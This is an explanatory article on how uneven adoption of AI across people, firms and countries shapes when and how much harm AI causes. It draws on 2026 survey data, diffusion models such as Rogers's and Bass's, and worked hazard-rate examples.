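# How uneven adoption of AI affects when its risks materialize

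## Adopter segments and who uses AI now

People, firms, criminals and governments adopt artificial intelligence (AI) when they begin to use AI systems and work them into what they do. Adoption is uneven. Some people tried OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT within days of its release on 30 November 2022, while about half of American adults still use no chatbot. Some users ask a question every few weeks, and others keep a conversation open all day.

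These differences affect when the risks of AI turn into harm. People can be harmed by talking to a chatbot only once they start using one. The timing of AI-assisted fraud depends instead on when fraudsters adopt the tools, and its victims may never have used AI themselves. The capabilities of AI systems limit how much harm is possible at any date, but who uses them, and how much, helps determine how much of that harm happens and who suffers it.

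### Rogers's five categories

Sociologists call the spread of a new idea or tool through a population diffusion. Most of the everyday vocabulary for it comes from the American sociologist Everett Rogers, who published *Diffusion of Innovations* in 1962. Rogers reviewed studies of farmers taking up new seed, doctors prescribing new drugs and many similar cases, and noticed that the number of new adopters per year tended to follow something close to a bell curve. The running total then forms an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens. He divided the bell curve at whole standard deviations (a measure of spread) from the average adoption date.

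| Category | Date of adoption | Share of adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators | More than two standard deviations before the average | 2.5% |
| Early adopters | Between two and one before | 13.5% |
| Early majority | Between one before and the average | 34% |
| Late majority | Between the average and one after | 34% |
| Laggards | More than one after | 16% |

The percentages follow from where Rogers cut the curve. Any bell curve has about 2.3% of its area more than two standard deviations below the average and about 13.6% in the next band. Rogers rounded these figures, so the shares would be the same for any technology whose adoption follows a bell curve, and the 13.5% for early adopters doesn't measure how many people have that temperament. There are three categories before the average adoption date and only two after it because Rogers left the last 16% undivided. He did find that earlier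 adopters had, on average, more schooling and higher social status, but he treated the categories as idealised types within a continuous range.

The scheme is hard to apply to a technology that is still spreading, because nobody knows the average date of adoption until adoption has finished. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults told the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, in February 2026 that they use chatbots. If every adult eventually uses one, the people starting now are the tail end of the early majority. But 40% of the non-users, a fifth of all adults, said they were not at all likely to start within a year. If that fifth never starts, 49 of an eventual 80 users per 100 adults, or 61%, have already adopted, and today's newcomers are well into the late majority.

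The looser term "adopter segment" is therefore often more useful. It means a group of people or organisations that take up a technology at a similar time or in a similar way, and it has no fixed percentage.

### Having AI, using it and handing work to it

Surveys of AI use often conflate four things that can change independently: access, adoption, intensity of use and delegation. A person has access if they could use AI through a free account, an employer's licence or a feature in software they already own. They have adopted it if they have started using it and still use it at least occasionally; a survey that asks whether someone has ever used AI also counts people who tried it once and stopped. Intensity is how much they use it, in hours, messages, tasks or computation, and a heavy user is someone who uses it far more than the typical user. Delegation means handing over a whole task and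 looking at the result, whereas a person chatting with a chatbot usually wants help with part of a task.

The gaps between having AI tools at work, using them regularly and delegating work to them can be large. In August 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker, 49% of US employees said their organisation had integrated AI tools, 32% used AI at work at least a few times a week, and 16% used it daily. The available evidence suggests that delegation was rarer still. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version it sells to organisations. The package increasingly included Codex, an agent that carries out a series of steps with little supervision, but ordinary chat and similar products still generated the overwhelming majority of the text that customers received. The records end in March 2026,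 so they would not show any later shift towards agents.

An early adopter of AI is not necessarily a heavy user. A person may have opened an account in December 2022 and used it only twice a year since. A June 2025 survey of 1,163 US adults, described in Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?*, hints at this difference. People aged 18 to 29 were the least likely to say they had not been using AI a year before, but they were also the most likely to say they now used it less, though only 11% said so.

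The firms in OpenAI's records, by contrast, used AI more heavily over time. Output across all ChatGPT Enterprise customers grew roughly sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, while output among organisations that were already customers in June 2025 grew nearly fourfold. Total output therefore rose by about six times its June level, and existing customers contributed nearly three times that level, or about half the growth. Adoption rates would not have shown this half, because it involved no new adopters.

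Rogers's curve describes the spread of a technology that stays more or less the same, such as a variety of seed corn, but AI changes quickly. The chatbot of 2022 answered questions in text, while an agent can work through a long job with access to a person's files, and the two differ in cost, abilities and risks. A major model release may therefore restart the curve, with a new set of innovators and a new late majority. The ChatGPT Enterprise customers fit this pattern, since many were early to buy a chatbot for their staff but were still near the beginning with agents in March 2026. This is an inference from Rogers's definitions and one company's data. It doesn't apply when a company puts a stronger model behind a product people already use, because they get the new capability without deciding anything.

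A default rollout, in which a company turns on a feature for all users of an existing product at once, is the extreme case of that exception. Pew found that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries that now appear at the top of search results, and 49% use chatbots. Some people who read the summaries would presumably say they do not use AI. In a late-2024 study by Gallup and Telescope, cited by Brookings, about 99% of Americans used at least one product with AI features in a given week, but only 36% realised that such products used AI.

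### The first users of ChatGPT

The most detailed picture of early chatbot users comes from an online survey that researchers in Oxford and Berlin ran in April 2023. *Who uses general-purpose AI?* (2026) reports the results from 344 people who had begun using ChatGPT in its first months. It identifies six considerations relevant to adoption: general usefulness, convenience, usefulness for the person's particular job, trust in AI, worry about privacy, and how much the chatbot felt like a social presence. It then sorts the respondents into four types, which Gerling, Teubner and Braesemann (2026) describe for a general audience in *Beyond the hype*.

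The AI Enthusiasts were highly engaged and wanted both productivity and something like company from the chatbot. They were the only group the researchers regarded as truly tech-savvy. The Naïve Pragmatists cared about convenience and results, and trusted the chatbot in ways that might expose them to risk. The Cautious Adopters found it useful but kept weighing the benefits against the drawbacks. The Reserved Explorers were trying it out and remained unconvinced. Three of the four groups had significant privacy concerns but used the chatbot anyway.

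In this snapshot, people who adopted AI at the same time could have little else in common, and an early adopter might be eager or doubtful. The first users also worried about privacy, which 54% of non-users in Pew's 2026 survey gave as a major reason for not using AI. This counts against the idea that caution keeps people away from AI and confidence brings them in.

The study doesn't support much more than that. It covered one product at one date, five months or less after release. Because it included no non-users or later adopters, it can't show which traits were particular to early users. With 344 people, even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about five percentage points on any share near a half, and the four types contain only 86 people each on average. The types are based on respondents' own reports, and no one observed what they did with ChatGPT. The proportions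 of each type among the first wave of users are unknown, as are the proportions among users now.

### Adults, workers and paying households in 2026

Pew surveyed a representative sample of 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. The question was in the present tense ("Do you ever use"), so the 49% who answered yes consider themselves current users. About half of them, 24% of all adults, use a chatbot daily. General statements about "chatbot users" combine heavy and light users, since 33% of users turn to a chatbot several times a day or almost constantly and 31% do so less often than several times a week.

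Age divides chatbot users from non-users more sharply than any other factor Pew reported. Two thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64, and 23% of those 65 and over. Use is also higher in upper-income families (66%) than in lower-income ones (41%). Although adults under 30 use chatbots the most, they are also the age group most likely to expect AI to affect society badly over the next twenty years (48%). Among non-users, 60% call lack of interest a major reason for not using chatbots, and only 5% think it highly likely that they will start within a year. If they are right, the remaining half of the population will adopt AI slowly, or through features that someone else turns on for them.

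Searching for information is the most common use of chatbots, at 42% of adults, while 20% seek medical advice, 10% emotional support and 4% companionship. Even the smaller percentages represent many people. Emotional uses are more common among younger adults, with one in five under 30 reporting that they use chatbots for emotional support or advice.

Gallup's August 2026 survey of a random sample of US employees found that 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and between 8% and 17% in every other industry.

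The Real-Time Population Survey, run by academic economists, covers adults aged 18 to 64. In May 2026, 45.2% of employed respondents reported using generative AI (which produces text, images or code) for their jobs, up from 40.7% the previous November. But that use occupied only 6.3% of all work hours, according to *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026). If users and non-users work equally long weeks, these figures imply that the average user spends about 14% of working time with AI, or about five and a half hours in a forty-hour week. That average could include a few people who use it for most of the day and many who use it for only minutes.

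Paying customers are a much smaller group. Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) found from the bank's card and transfer records that about 3% of its customer households paid for an AI service in early 2026. Around 60% of the payers spent $20 a month or less, and 7% spent more than $100, or roughly one customer household in 500. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reported a somewhat lower figure, about 2% of households, using data from PNC, another American bank. PNC's *Consumer Health Check* (2026) gives the underlying rates for January 2026 as 0.6% of households in the bottom third by income, 1.3% in the middle third and 3.0% in the top third. Because the thirds are equal in size, these rates average 1.6%, close to the rounded figure in the news report.

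Payment is an imperfect sign of heavy use. Neither bank would count an account that an employer pays for, and Bank of America identified AI services by merchant name, which would probably miss subscriptions billed through a phone maker's app store. Some young people use free versions or have parents who pay. Still, the banks' transaction records don't depend on memory, as survey answers do. The gap between 49% and 3% gives some idea of how few people value AI enough to buy more of it.

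### Different use within the same job

Occupation explains only part of these differences. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, using four waves of the Real-Time Population Survey between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers named their occupation and saw a list of its ten most important tasks, taken from a US government database. They ticked the tasks they regularly did, and then the ones for which they had used generative AI. The researchers then calculated each task's adoption rate, which is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it.

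The researchers call the result "widespread but shallow". Workers use AI in nearly every kind of office work, but it is the normal method for hardly any task. According to a summary of the same title from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (2026), at least one in five workers uses AI in more than 80% of occupations and for more than 40% of tasks. The share of occupations in which at least half of workers use it is only 40%, and the equivalent share of tasks is below 3%.

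Within an occupation, some people use AI and others who do much the same work do not. In the July version of their abstract, Bick and colleagues report that some individuals systematically use AI for more tasks than others doing similar work. This is consistent with adoption depending on habits, interest, confidence or employers' rules, as well as on how well the technology fits the job.

Economists have published scores that predict which jobs generative AI is most likely to affect, based on descriptions of the work. Bick and colleagues compared several of these scores with actual use and found that they account for between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than the scores predict, and the researchers suggest that modest technical skills and rules on compliance and data privacy are reasons. People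 with a lot of autonomy use it more than predicted. The scores are a weak guide to when a harm or benefit will reach an occupation, since two occupations with the same score may be years apart in use.

Firms' use of AI is similarly shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a paper based on the 2026 AI supplement to the US Census Bureau's business survey, found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales.

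### Gender, firm size and country

American men and women are now about equally likely to use chatbots, but men are more likely to use them daily. In 2024, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots. By February 2026, 50% of men and 47% of women used them, a difference that Pew does not treat as a gap. However, 27% of men and 20% of women used them every day, which is 54% of the men who use chatbots and 43% of the women who do. A survey that measured only adoption would not show this difference, and men probably still send most chatbot messages.

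British data from 2023 and 2024 suggest one reason why fewer women than men used generative AI. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, Stephany and Duszynski (2026) analysed two waves of a government survey with about 9,200 respondents in total. They found that 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was widest among people worried about AI's effects on society, especially on mental health and the environment, and exceeded 45 percentage points among younger, digitally fluent people with strong concerns. Stephany and Duszynski argue that women's hesitation may be a reasonable response to real risks rather than a sign that they lack skill. Because each wave surveyed different people, the data cannot show that worry came first, and people may also worry more about a tool they do not use. If this interpretation is right, the people most alert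 to certain harms were underrepresented among frequent users in those years, so AI companies may have received fewer complaints from them.

Large firms report using AI more often than small ones. The U.S. Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks, and its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts overall use between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. Between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI six months later. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* shows that the rate in August 2026 ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest. Industry adds to the effect of size, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found rates of 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Chatterji and colleagues found that American public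 companies that buy ChatGPT Enterprise are larger and more valuable than those that don't, and spend more on research and development.

The difference between small and large firms disappears when workers are surveyed instead of firms. In the Brookings survey, 29% of people working in small businesses used generative AI for work, compared with 27% in larger ones. The sample was modest (236 and 627 people, respectively) and dates from June 2025, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the contrast with the Census. Part of the explanation is that a firm counts as a user if AI is used anywhere inside it, which is more likely in a firm with more employees. But if 28% of workers used AI independently of one another, 63% of three-person firms would contain at least one user, while the Census rate for the smallest firms is about 20%. This is probably both because users cluster in the same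 firms and because owners who fill in the form do not count an employee's own chatbot account as the firm's use of AI. Such unsanctioned use is the kind employers are least able to supervise.

Countries also differ mostly in how intensively they use AI. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* concludes that AI is spreading quickly through developing countries compared with earlier technologies, because it runs on phones and internet connections people already have and because low-cost tools are available. But people in these countries still use AI much less often and in less depth than people in rich countries, which the Bank attributes to unreliable electricity, expensive devices and data, a shortage of digital skills, and systems poorly adapted to local conditions. In many of these countries, users are still a small fraction of the population.

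The World Bank also plots countries by their readiness for AI, using an index from the news organisation Tortoise Media that separates total capacity from capacity per person. China and the United States lead on total capacity, while Israel, Singapore and Switzerland rank high per person. Ethiopia and Kenya are low on both. Readiness is closer to access than to use, so the ranking suggests where use could grow rather than how much there is now. First-time users in late-adopting countries may also typically start with a much more capable system than Americans had in 2022.

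### Why the headline rates disagree

Published figures for AI use in the United States in 2026 range from about 2% to over 50%, but hardly any of them contradict one another.

| Source | Date | Who | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | Adults | Ever uses a chatbot | 49% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | Adults | Uses a chatbot daily | 24% |
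| Nordqvist | May 2026 | Employed adults aged 18 to 64 | Uses generative AI for work | 45.2% |
| Gallup | August 2026 | Employees | Uses AI at work a few times a year or more | 53% |
| Gallup | August 2026 | Employees | Uses AI at work daily | 16% |
| U.S. Census Bureau | December 2025 to May 2026 | Businesses | AI in any business function | 17–20% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | November 2025 to January 2026 | Businesses, weighted by employees | AI in at least one function | 32% |
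| Bank of America Institute | Early 2026 | Customer households | Pays for an AI service | About 3% |

Measured AI adoption depends heavily on how firms are counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI, and that weighting the same answers by each firm's number of employees raises the share to 32%. The unweighted figure mostly reflects tiny firms, because most American businesses are tiny. The weighted figure is the share of employment in firms that use AI, and many of those employees may never use it themselves.

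Adoption figures can also be confusing because they use different denominators. Brookings reported that 21% of adults used generative AI professionally, and that 27% to 29% of workers did. The first figure is lower because it is a share of all adults, including retired people and others without a job.

Estimates of AI use depend on how use is defined. Among American workers in 2026, Pew found 38% using chatbots for tasks at work, the Real-Time Population Survey found 45.2% using generative AI, and Gallup found 53% using AI of any kind at least a few times a year. Some of the increase is growth between February and August, but each survey also used a broader category than the one before. AI companies' own logs count messages, so they give the most weight to the heaviest users.

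How a survey recruits respondents can affect its estimate of AI adoption more than any other factor. In 2025 the Census Bureau put the share of firms using AI at about 9%, while the consulting firm McKinsey reported 72%. Economists cited by Brookings attributed the difference to the samples, because the Census Bureau surveyed a representative sample of businesses, few of them large, while McKinsey surveyed a convenience sample that overrepresented big corporations.

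Comparisons over time need the most care because the survey questions have changed. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one, so the new wording explains part of the apparent rise from about 9% of firms in mid-2025 to 17% or more that winter. Pew also changed its question. In August 2024, it asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and 33% of adults said they had, including any who had tried one and given up. In 2026, 49% said they currently use one, so the share of current users probably grew by more than the 16 points between the two figures.

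## How the mix of users changes the amount and timing of harm

If half the adults in each of two countries use chatbots, one country could still have several times as many harmed users as the other, because its users spend longer with the chatbots or are more vulnerable to them.

### Users, intensity and hazard rate

A simple way to take these differences into account is to divide users into segments, work out the expected harm in each, and add up the results:

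H(t) = Σ Nᵢ(t) × uᵢ(t) × hᵢ(t)

H(t) is the expected harm in month t, and Σ sums over all segments. Nᵢ is the number of users in segment i, uᵢ is their intensity of use (how much each of them uses AI in a month), and hᵢ is the hazard rate, the expected number of harmful events per unit of use. The product Nᵢuᵢ is the segment's exposure, the total use from which harm could arise.

The population's average hazard rate is total harm divided by total exposure. Each segment counts towards this average in proportion to its share of exposure, so a shift in those shares can change the average even if every segment's hazard rate stays the same. Statisticians call this a composition effect.

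Risk analysts already multiply similar factors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI paper, models the risk of AI misuse with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Attackers correspond to users and attempts to intensity, while the probability of success and the damage together act as a hazard rate weighted by severity.

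*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), a companion report, applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. No single factor was the main source of the estimated increase in risk from AI. Nine security experts estimated AI's effect for one of the scenarios, and their answers varied much more on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than on the chances of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed one. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but the experts' answers suggest that it is harder to estimate how many people will misuse AI, and how often, than how well it will work for them.

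Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method suits diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as labour market disruption. The segment formula also handles these risks poorly, because a displaced worker's loss depends on decisions by employers, competitors and customers, and is hard to assign to a particular hour of AI use.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company offers a chatbot that occasionally causes one kind of harm. Early users suffer 1 harm per 100,000 user-months (a user-month is one person using the chatbot for one month), majority users suffer 2, and late users suffer 5. The company runs a pilot with 10 million people, most of them early users, and later reaches 120 million.

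| Segment | Harms per 100,000 user-months | Users in pilot | Monthly harms in pilot | Users in mass use | Monthly harms in mass use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 8 million | 80 | 10 million | 100 |
| Majority | 2 | 2 million | 40 | 80 million | 1,600 |
| Late | 5 | 0 | 0 | 30 million | 1,500 |
| Total | | 10 million | 120 | 120 million | 3,200 |

The number of users grows 12-fold and the number of harms about 27-fold, although no segment's hazard rate changes. The average hazard rate rises from 1.2 to 2.7 per 100,000 user-months because vulnerable people make up a larger share of users. Multiplying the pilot's 120 harms by 12 would give a forecast of 1,440, less than half the true figure. Late users, who were absent from the pilot, make up a quarter of the final population and suffer 47% of the harms.

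A pilot can also overestimate harm. If the hazard rates are 5 for early users, 2 for the majority and 1 for late users, the pilot produces 440 harms a month and mass use produces 2,400. Scaling up the pilot then predicts 5,280, more than twice the true figure. Either ordering of the hazard rates is plausible, depending on the harm. People who give an unfinished agent access to their files are probably early users, and they may lose data that more cautious people would not have put at risk. Late users, though, may be less practised at spotting a wrong answer. A pilot of a single product could therefore overestimate one harm and underestimate another.

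The comparison between early and late users also depends on whether risk is measured per month or per message. The example treats every user-month alike, even though some people use AI much more than others. Suppose early users send 500 messages a month and late users send 50. At the original hazard rates, early users suffer one harm per 50 million messages and late users one per million. Late users' risk is then five times that of early users per month, but fifty times per message.

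If late users later send as many messages as early ones, and the danger per message stays the same, their monthly hazard rate will rise tenfold. Usage tends to grow after adoption. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), six months after signing up, people were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. These figures exclude people who sent no messages in the four weeks after opening an account. Among the people counted, exposure to a harm that arises message by message would rise by half within six months, even with no new adopters.

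### How each segment grows

The example compares two dates and leaves out the path between them. The standard equation for that path comes from the marketing scholar Frank Bass, in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969):

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, so 1 − F is the fraction still to come. The second bracket is the rate at which those remaining people adopt. The coefficient of innovation, p, is a constant tendency to adopt regardless of how many others have, for example because of advertising or curiosity. The coefficient of imitation, q, is multiplied by F, so its influence grows as people see friends and colleagues using the product. At launch F is zero, so only p matters. Imitation then speeds up adoption until few people are left, and the total number of adopters follows an S-curve. Bass tested the model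 on eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well in historical data.

Small differences in p can move the peak in new adoption by years. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of new adopters is highest at time ln(q/p)/(p + q). The online textbook *Product Adoption and Diffusion* gives average values from past products of 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and 0.38 to 0.53 for q. If q is 0.4 and time is in years, adoption peaks after six years when p is 0.03, but after fifteen when p is 0.001. When p is larger than q, adoption is fastest at launch and then declines. *The Bass Model* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn) associates this pattern with blockbuster films. A default rollout resembles an extreme version of this pattern.

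Bass called the two kinds of buyers innovators and imitators, but everyone in his equation has the same p and q. Van den Bulte and Joshi (2006), in *New Product Diffusion with Influentials and Imitators*, point out that it therefore does not describe two pre-existing groups. They give each group its own equation:

- adoption rate among influentials = p₁ + q₁F₁
- adoption rate among imitators = p₂ + q₂[wF₁ + (1 − w)F₂]

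Influentials respond only to one another, while imitators respond to both groups and give influentials a weight of w. If p₂ is zero and w is positive, no imitator adopts until some influentials have. Adoption can then dip between an early wave and a later one, and an observer might mistake the dip for the end of growth. Across 33 historical datasets, this two-group model fit better than the standard Bass model.

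Bass curves can turn the worked example into a timeline. The coefficients are also invented, and for simplicity the segments do not influence one another. With time in years, early users have p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, majority users 0.02 and 0.6, and late users 0.005 and 0.45. The segment sizes and original hazard rates come from the mass-use case above.

| Years after launch | Users | Harms per month | Harms per 100,000 user-months |
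|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 million | 190 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 44 million | 870 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 100 million | 2,370 | 2.4 |
| 15 | 117 million | 3,060 | 2.6 |

Harm keeps growing after adoption has slowed. Between years 10 and 15, the number of users rises by 17% and the number of harms by 29%. Adoption reaches half its final level after about six years, while monthly harms reach half theirs after a little over seven. If the hazard rates are reversed, so that early users are the vulnerable ones, monthly harms reach half their final level about two years sooner, after five and a quarter years. Each person adopts on the same date in both cases.

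The Bass model is better suited to exploring such possibilities than to predicting dates for AI. Lilien and colleagues warn that analysts can estimate its coefficients well only after several observations of actual sales, and that most past data come from products that succeeded. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), a Bass model fitted to early sales missed later ones by 47% on average because the S-shaped curve had not yet appeared, while a model of individual households' decisions missed by 16%. Few quantitative models of AI's spread exist, according to *Toward a new AI winter* (2026). One study it cites, of a single American college or university, found that AI adoption outpaced classical benchmarks by a factor of 2.34.

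### Harms that accumulate and harms where one event is enough

Many harms, such as those from bad medical advice or lost data, add up case by case as people use AI. The total at any time depends on how much each group of users has used AI and how often that use causes harm. There is usually some warning, because a few cases occur among the first users if those users are vulnerable at all.

For other harms a single event may account for most of the damage. An example would be a user who builds and releases a dangerous pathogen with an AI system's help. What matters then is the probability that it has happened at least once. If each query carries an independent probability p of causing the event (a different p from Bass's), the probability of at least one event in n queries is

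1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each query independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing the event, the probability that it has happened at least once is about 0.1% after a million queries and 63% after a billion. The probability passes 50% at about 693 million queries. A service that handles a million queries a day would reach that number in just under two years, and one that handles 100 million a day would reach it in a week. Heavier use makes the event likely to happen sooner but does not make it more severe.

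With several segments, the probability of no event is approximately e^(−Σnᵢpᵢ), where the sum is the expected number of events across all segments, as in the segment formula. A very small segment can account for most of that sum. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 malicious users each have a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing the event, and 100 million other users each have a one in 10 billion chance. The malicious users are 0.001% of the population but account for ten elevenths of the risk. The date of the event then depends mainly on when those 1,000 people obtain a capable system, and very little on the general adoption rate.

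*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) observes that only a few people have so far been able to end civilisation, and that biotechnology may give similar power to thousands or millions. It models a civilisation's lifespan with two parameters. In the simplest model of this kind, if E people each have an independent probability P of using such power in a given year, the median time until someone uses it is about 0.7/(E × P) years. If P is one in a million, that is about 700 years with a thousand such people and about eight months with a million.

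### Harms that need a critical mass

Some harms hardly exist until enough people use AI. When few job applicants use it to write cover letters, employers can learn something from the letters. Once most applicants do, the letters may stop being informative, and people who write their own lose a way to stand out. In such cases, a segment's hazard rate is not fixed, because it depends on how many other people use AI.

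The sociologist Mark Granovetter developed the standard way of analysing decisions that depend on what other people decide in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. His main illustration is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 then joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the riot stops after one person, although the two crowds are almost identical.

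In general, r(t + 1) = T[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of people acting at time t and T(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when r(t + 1) = r(t). Granovetter applied this to crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation while keeping the average fixed, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2.

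Granovetter listed the spread of innovations among the possible uses of his model. Applied to AI, the model implies that uneven willingness to adopt can determine whether a critical mass forms. A population with some enthusiasts and some determined refusers could reach mass use when a more uniform population with the same average attitude would not. A survey of average attitudes alone would not show this difference.

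Chance also affects the outcome. If crowds of 100 form at random from a population with evenly spread thresholds, 37% of them will contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% will stop after one person. Two towns with the same kinds of people could therefore have very different outcomes, and so could two pilots of the same product. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that real groups may be more predictable than this. In their version of the model, a small amount of randomness in each person's behaviour made the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group.

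A critical mass of users can form within a single industry. If a harm required a third of colleagues to be daily users, it could already affect technology firms, where Gallup found by far the most daily use, while the national rate seemed too low to cause it.

### Why average risk can fall when nobody becomes safer

In the worked example, everyone who starts using the chatbot keeps using it. In practice, some people stop, and those most at risk often stop first. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) explains how this can mislead anyone who looks only at the average.

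In their simplest case, 80% of people face a constant hazard rate of 0.06 per period and 20% face a constant 0.01. Anyone who suffers the event leaves the population. The average hazard rate starts at 0.05. After 50 periods, most of the high-risk people have left, so they make up only about 25% of those remaining, and the average has fallen to about 0.022. No individual's risk has changed, though an observer might conclude that people become safer with time. Vaupel and Yashin suggest that this could explain why former prisoners and former smokers seem less likely to relapse the longer they have gone without doing so.

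The same could happen with a chatbot. If some users are prone to becoming dependent on it and quit after being harmed, reports of harm per user will fall among those who joined at the same time. The company may credit a safety update or its users' growing experience. Meanwhile, more vulnerable people may be joining, which raises the average. These effects can cancel out, leaving the overall rate steady even though vulnerable early users have left and vulnerable new users have replaced them.

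Random assignment does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a safeguard reduces the hazard rate of high-risk users by a constant amount and does nothing for anyone else. As high-risk users leave both the treated and control groups, the measured difference between them shrinks towards zero, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the safeguard had stopped working.

Vaupel and Yashin describe populations in which the overall death rate rises even though every group's rate falls, because the group at highest risk now survives in larger numbers. They also note that making an activity safer can increase deaths if enough additional people take it up. For example, if a cure for lung cancer led more people to smoke, the new smokers would still face a higher risk of heart disease. Similarly, a widely publicised safeguard might attract people who had avoided AI out of worry and expose them to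 harms the safeguard does not prevent.

Another of their examples concerns people who become frail and never recover. When frail people die quickly enough, the long-run death rate depends on how fast people become frail and not on how dangerous frailty is, because nearly everyone who becomes frail soon dies anyway. In one calculation they cite, halving the death rate among the frail hardly changed the overall death rate, while halving the rate at which people became frail cut it by 30%. Similarly, if ordinary users drift into a dependent state that soon leads to harm, preventing that drift could matter more than modestly improving help for those already dependent.

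### What the model leaves out

The segment formula allows hazard rates to change over time, and one reason they change is that users learn. Some get better at checking answers, which lowers their hazard rate, while others come to trust the system and give it riskier tasks. OpenAI observed that users' range of tasks grew, which suggests that how a person uses AI in their first month may poorly predict how they use it in their sixth.

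The product also changes. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, which can alter the hazard rates of every segment at once. Langrené and colleagues describe extensions of the Bass model that cover successive generations of a product and adopters who stop using it. These extensions improve estimates of how many people use each version, but the hazard rates must be estimated separately.

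Users can also affect one another's risks, for example by warning a friend about a false answer or passing it on to a thousand people. The Bass model covers users' influence on adoption but not on harm. Harm to bystanders fits the formula only if the analyst counts each event against the user who caused it. Even then, the number of events depends on how many potential victims there are and how well they can defend themselves.

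Finally, the formula for a single catastrophic event applies only if queries are independent, but millions of people may be using the same model with the same flaw. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that a model has a flaw that causes the event once in every million queries, and that a model without the flaw never causes it. The average probability per query is still one in a billion, and the expected number of events in a billion queries is still one. But the probability of at least one event is only about 0.1%, compared with 63% if queries are independent. If the flaw does exist, a billion queries will cause about a thousand events.

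## Whether slow average adoption delays the risks

If harm grows with use, slow adoption should give people time to prepare for it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for this view in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal, and they expect AI to change society no faster than people and organisations can absorb it, which could take decades.

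### Invention, application and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages, each with its own speed. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model behind a chatbot. Companies apply it in products, such as a code editor with AI built in. The products then diffuse as people adopt them and change how they work. Progress in one stage doesn't automatically speed up the next, so hospitals may not buy software any sooner just because a model scores twice as well on a test.

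Narayanan restates the argument in later slides of the same title, made for a World Bank conference, and splits diffusion into two stages. The first is early adoption, when individuals might make simple apps with AI, and the second is adaptation, when habits and organisations change. Narayanan also stresses that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

The essay argues that AI spreads especially slowly in uses with serious consequences. A critical reply from the AI Futures Project, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, quotes much of its evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning that base decisions about people on predictions of their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old, and they found none that used transformers, the type of model behind today's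 chatbots. Hospitals have reason to be careful. Software company Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice and gave doctors far too many false alarms. Regulation slows such uses further. Self-driving cars took over two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand each round of road tests.

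Generative AI seemed to spread much faster than personal computers did. In August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of US adults used it, while personal computers had reached 20% after three years. But most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the comparison doesn't account for computers' higher price and more intensive use.

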